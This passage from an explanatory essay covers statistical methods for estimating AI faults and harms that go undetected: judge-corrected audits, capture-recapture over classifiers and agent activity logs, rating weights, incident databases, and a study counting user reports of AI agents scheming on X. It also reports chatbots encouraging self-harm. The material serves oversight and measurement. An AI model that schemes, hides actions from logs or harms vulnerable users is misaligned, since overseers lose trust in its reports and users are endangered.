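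Another approach avoids the division. People check a random sample, and an AI judge checks both that sample and all the other conversations. Suppose people find faults in 3% of the sample, while the judge flags 5% of the sample but only 4% of all conversations. The sample probably contained more faults than usual, so the estimate should be a little below 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula as

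estimate = 3% + *λ* × (4% − 5%),

where *λ* is larger the more the judge's verdicts help to predict the people's. At *λ* = 1 the estimate is 2%, and at *λ* = 0 the developer ignores the judge. Any fault that the people can't recognize is still missing from the result.

### Comparing two detectors

If two detectors have searched the same material, the overlap between their findings indicates how much both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. In general,

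*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *b*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each detector found and *b* is the number that both found. Software engineers have used the method since 1992, with each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

The permission-prompt experiment is a good test of capture-recapture because the number of planted commands is known to be 1,053. People caught 143 of them, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. These counts give an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978.

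| | Classifier caught it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 |
| Person missed it | 800 | 110 (estimate: 35) |

The estimate of 978 is only 7% too low, mostly because the classifier alone caught 89% of the commands. A developer would want to know how many commands both missed. The true number was 110, but the method implies 35, less than a third of that.

The method assumes that the detectors are independent, so that people catch the same share of commands whether or not the classifier catches them. But people caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5.2% of those it missed. The most likely reason is that some commands looked more dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. Fatigue can't explain the pattern by itself, because it affected only the people.

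An example shows why this makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 500 obvious faults and 500 subtle ones, and that each of two detectors catches 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. Each detector finds 500 faults, and 340 of these are found by both (320 obvious and 20 subtle), so the estimate is 500 × 500 / 340, or about 735 instead of 1,000. The overlap is large because both detectors mainly find the same obvious faults, which makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. If the second detector instead catches 20% of the obvious faults and 80% of the subtle ones, the overlap falls to 160 and the estimate rises to about 1,560.

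False alarms also make the estimate too high. If one detector has found every fault and only half of the other's findings are real, the formula gives twice the true number. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* derives the general rule that the estimate is inversely proportional to the share of findings that are real.

Capture-recapture works much better when the detectors fail for different reasons. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In the main condition, Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the software that forwarded two activity logs. On average, 6.8% of the agents' actions appeared in neither the logs nor a third record, which showed the state the agents had left their environment in.

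The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs when it was estimated from all three records, but in only 10 when it was estimated from the two logs. The same shutdown had removed actions from both logs, so comparing them revealed little about what was missing. The third record, the final state, didn't depend on the software that had shut down, though it couldn't show actions that an agent had later undone. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. If all of them count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.

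The method can also fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so a developer would have had no reason to doubt the estimate. Theodoro therefore concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the logs work.

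If a developer suspects that its detectors share a weakness, it can multiply the estimated number of joint misses by some factor to allow for this. In the permission-prompt data, a factor of 2 would give 70, and a factor of about 3.1 would give the true 110. But nobody could have worked out the right factor from the other three numbers in the table alone.

### Weighting the ratings that people give

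Audits cost money, and many developers would rather use the ratings they already have and correct for the fact that the users who rate answers aren't typical.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes sorting conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. For example:

| Topic | Conversations | Ratings | Positive ratings |
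|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 8,000 | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Medical | 2,000 | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 280 | 172 (61%) |

*Invented numbers.*

The raw figure of 61% is misleading because medical conversations received most of the ratings but were only a fifth of all conversations. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Counting each programming rating 100 times and each medical rating ten times gives the same result. These weights are the inverse of the probability that a user left a rating, so statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting.

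It works if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. That is a strong assumption, and it is false whenever ratings are missing not at random within a topic. A selection model tries to correct for this by specifying how a user's opinion affects her chance of rating. If dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then

odds of satisfaction among all users = *k* × odds among those who rate.

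With *k* = 3, overall satisfaction in the example rises from 82% to 92%. If satisfied users are instead three times as likely to rate, it falls to 65%. The 280 ratings fit all three figures equally well, so the developer has to learn *k* another way. It could ask a random sample of users to rate and compare their answers with the ratings people volunteer, much as researchers did when they had Yahoo's radio listeners rate randomly chosen songs.

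### Bounds without assumptions

A developer that knows nothing about the people who didn't rate can still calculate the best and worst cases. In the example, 172 users gave positive ratings and 9,720 gave no rating. If everyone in the second group was dissatisfied, 1.7% of users were satisfied, and if everyone in that group was satisfied, 98.9% were. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing answers, here 97.2%. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide. Charles Manski later developed them into a general method.

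For thumbs ratings, the bounds mainly show that the ratings establish almost nothing without an assumption about the users who didn't rate. The bounds are more useful for surveys with a good response rate. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether they had a serious problem. If 600 reply and 60 of them say yes, the share of users with a serious problem is between 6% and 46%, leaving aside sampling error.

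Knowing why people didn't answer can narrow the range, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) showed with a survey of HIV in Malawi. Some people had no result for reasons unrelated to whether they had HIV, so the paper treated them as similar to everyone else and made no assumption about the others without results. Suppose an email failure kept 300 of the 400 missing users in the developer's survey from receiving the question. Then only 100 users ignored it, and the range shrinks to between 9% and 23%.

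*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes narrowing such bounds with AI-generated measurements. For chatbot ratings, a model could guess from the text of a conversation how satisfied the user was. The guess would help least with satisfied users who haven't noticed that an answer is wrong, because even their real ratings would be misleading.

### What incident databases count

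Outsiders can't plant faults in a company's product or audit its conversations. They mostly rely on public databases of AI incidents, in which the number of entries depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance that an incident is recorded.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as conversations or miles driven. If the number of entries triples in a year, the cause could be a tripling of any one of the three factors.

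The choice of database can matter more than any of these. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from an OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Someone who used only the last would have found less than 4% of the total.

Mengesha and colleagues explain some of the differences. The OECD monitor uses AI to sort news stories, and it may count an incident again if another article appears more than four days later. It can therefore have too many entries for famous incidents and none for obscure ones. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions checked by human editors. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, so the count could fall noticeably if a few of them lost interest.

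Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between the two databases (capture-recapture) would make them look far more complete than they are. Both rely heavily on news reports, so an incident that no journalist covers will probably be missing from both.

### How Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm

To separate these influences, Mengesha and colleagues first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately, using the best evidence available.

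| Tier | How to make the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read it directly from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file by law |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Census data and a survey about scams |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No usable public figures exist |
| 4 | Decline to give an estimate | The experts can't agree, or their range is too wide |

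The conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. At the second tier, incident databases provide only a minimum for the true number of harms.

The main example concerns the number of conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. An AI model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

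Almost all of this jump came from two entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a count of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm. Neither describes thousands of newly discovered incidents. The OpenAI figure's place in the count is also doubtful, because it describes what users said, and the question was how chatbots replied. The other ten matches in 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

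The OECD monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Raw matches also rose sharply in the other database, while individual cases there rose from two to six.

Mengesha and colleagues combined several sources for their own estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's published test results, they inferred that about 60% of the default model's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, and that the share fell to about 8% by the end of that year. They applied these figures to all chatbot users in the US.

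| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots caused less harm per conversation, but total harm grew because use grew faster than safety improved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the label had only a 59% chance of being correct. There was a 32% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify and a 10% chance that the harm rate was rising.

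The totals are probably too high. OpenAI's test results came from conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot may do much better in ordinary ones. If harmful replies were a tenth as common in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but harm would still have grown by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because a constant error cancels out when years are compared.

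But the error may not have been constant. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60%, and the estimate assumes that rival chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they improved more slowly, total harm grew faster than estimated.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use to help insurers. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, but concluded that public data can't provide an absolute rate. Their index of incidents includes news reports, lawsuits and the numbers of accounts and items that companies removed. In 2024, a single automated removal of shared chat links made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative. Trout and colleagues left it out because it resulted from a change of policy, and the index would otherwise have mainly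 measured that decision. The number of banned accounts has the same problem, since it rises if a company enforces its rules more strictly, even if users behave no worse.

### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies also have to act on late and incomplete reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts these agencies' methods to classify each type of AI incident into one of six phases. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence", through rare incidents, rapid growth and a high stable level, to a level that safeguards have reduced. The wording of the first phase leaves open the possibility that incidents occurred without leaving any evidence.

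Before choosing a phase, they adjust the number of incidents in three ways. The first adjustment is for late reports:

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by now.

If 40% of incidents normally reach the database within two months, ten recorded incidents from two months ago suggest a true figure of 25. This corrects for late reports but not for incidents that nobody will ever report, and the estimate for a month with no records is still zero.

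They then divide by exposure and adjust for media attention, which they measure by Google searches for the topic. This last step could remove part of the real trend, because a wave of deepfake fraud, for example, can itself lead more people to search for "deepfake".

Self-driving cars allow a rare test of the approach, because companies that test them in California must report the miles they drive and must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months didn't raise it much. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

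The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, but companies reported at least one collision to the state in every one of those months. The lack of incidents in the database was therefore no evidence about whether any self-driving car had crashed.

This comparison is a little unfair to the database. The state's figures include minor bumps that no journalist would cover, and the database also includes crashes outside California. The database may well be more reliable for deaths. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car would make the news, so a month without a recorded death is probably good evidence that there was none.

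Late reports don't explain the mismatch either. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, long enough to distort the most recent months, but most of the period was already years in the past at the time of the analysis.

The number of driving incidents in the database hardly changed between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per million miles driven seemed to fall, though this could have been chance. Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. They found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This may be an early warning, but popularity on GitHub is a weaker measure of use than miles driven. They acknowledge that their deepfake results describe patterns of reporting more than the underlying risk.

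They recommend that experts decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. As an example, they used news reports in the database to identify when self-driving companies entered or left California, without looking at the state's data. This worked fairly well, but it identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

### Counting scheming on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for reports of AI scheming on X instead of relying on journalists. They collected 3.39 million posts with images or shared chats, and an AI model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant. A more capable model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these.

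The total depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows partial evidence or minor behavior. A minimum of 6 would have left 182. The model agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but the test covered only 52 posts. Some screenshots may also be fake.

The trend is more informative. Identified incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold. If people had just become more eager to post about scheming, all three should have grown at similar rates, so increased interest alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

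Increased use might explain the rise in reported scheming. Several popular agents and models appeared during those five months, and if people gave agents three times as much work, the rate of scheming per task may hardly have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues couldn't calculate that rate because they had no figures for how many tasks agents performed. They accept that wider use, new models or changes in reporting could all have contributed.

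They also think substantial underreporting is likely. Professional developers may have to keep their work confidential, less technical users may not recognize scheming, and people who see something undramatic may not bother to post. Users without an X account are missing. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but they consider it impossible to say by how much without AI companies' internal monitoring data.

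A company with such data could estimate what share of incidents users post on X, and from that the total number. Suppose a developer audits a random sample of its agents' work and confirms 400 cases of scheming, two of which users had posted on X. That is about 0.5%, so if 100 of the incidents on X involved this developer's agents, there were about 20,000 in all. With only two matches, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,500 to 165,000. To narrow that range, the developer would have to confirm thousands of cases, or ask users who had clearly noticed the scheming whether they had told anyone.
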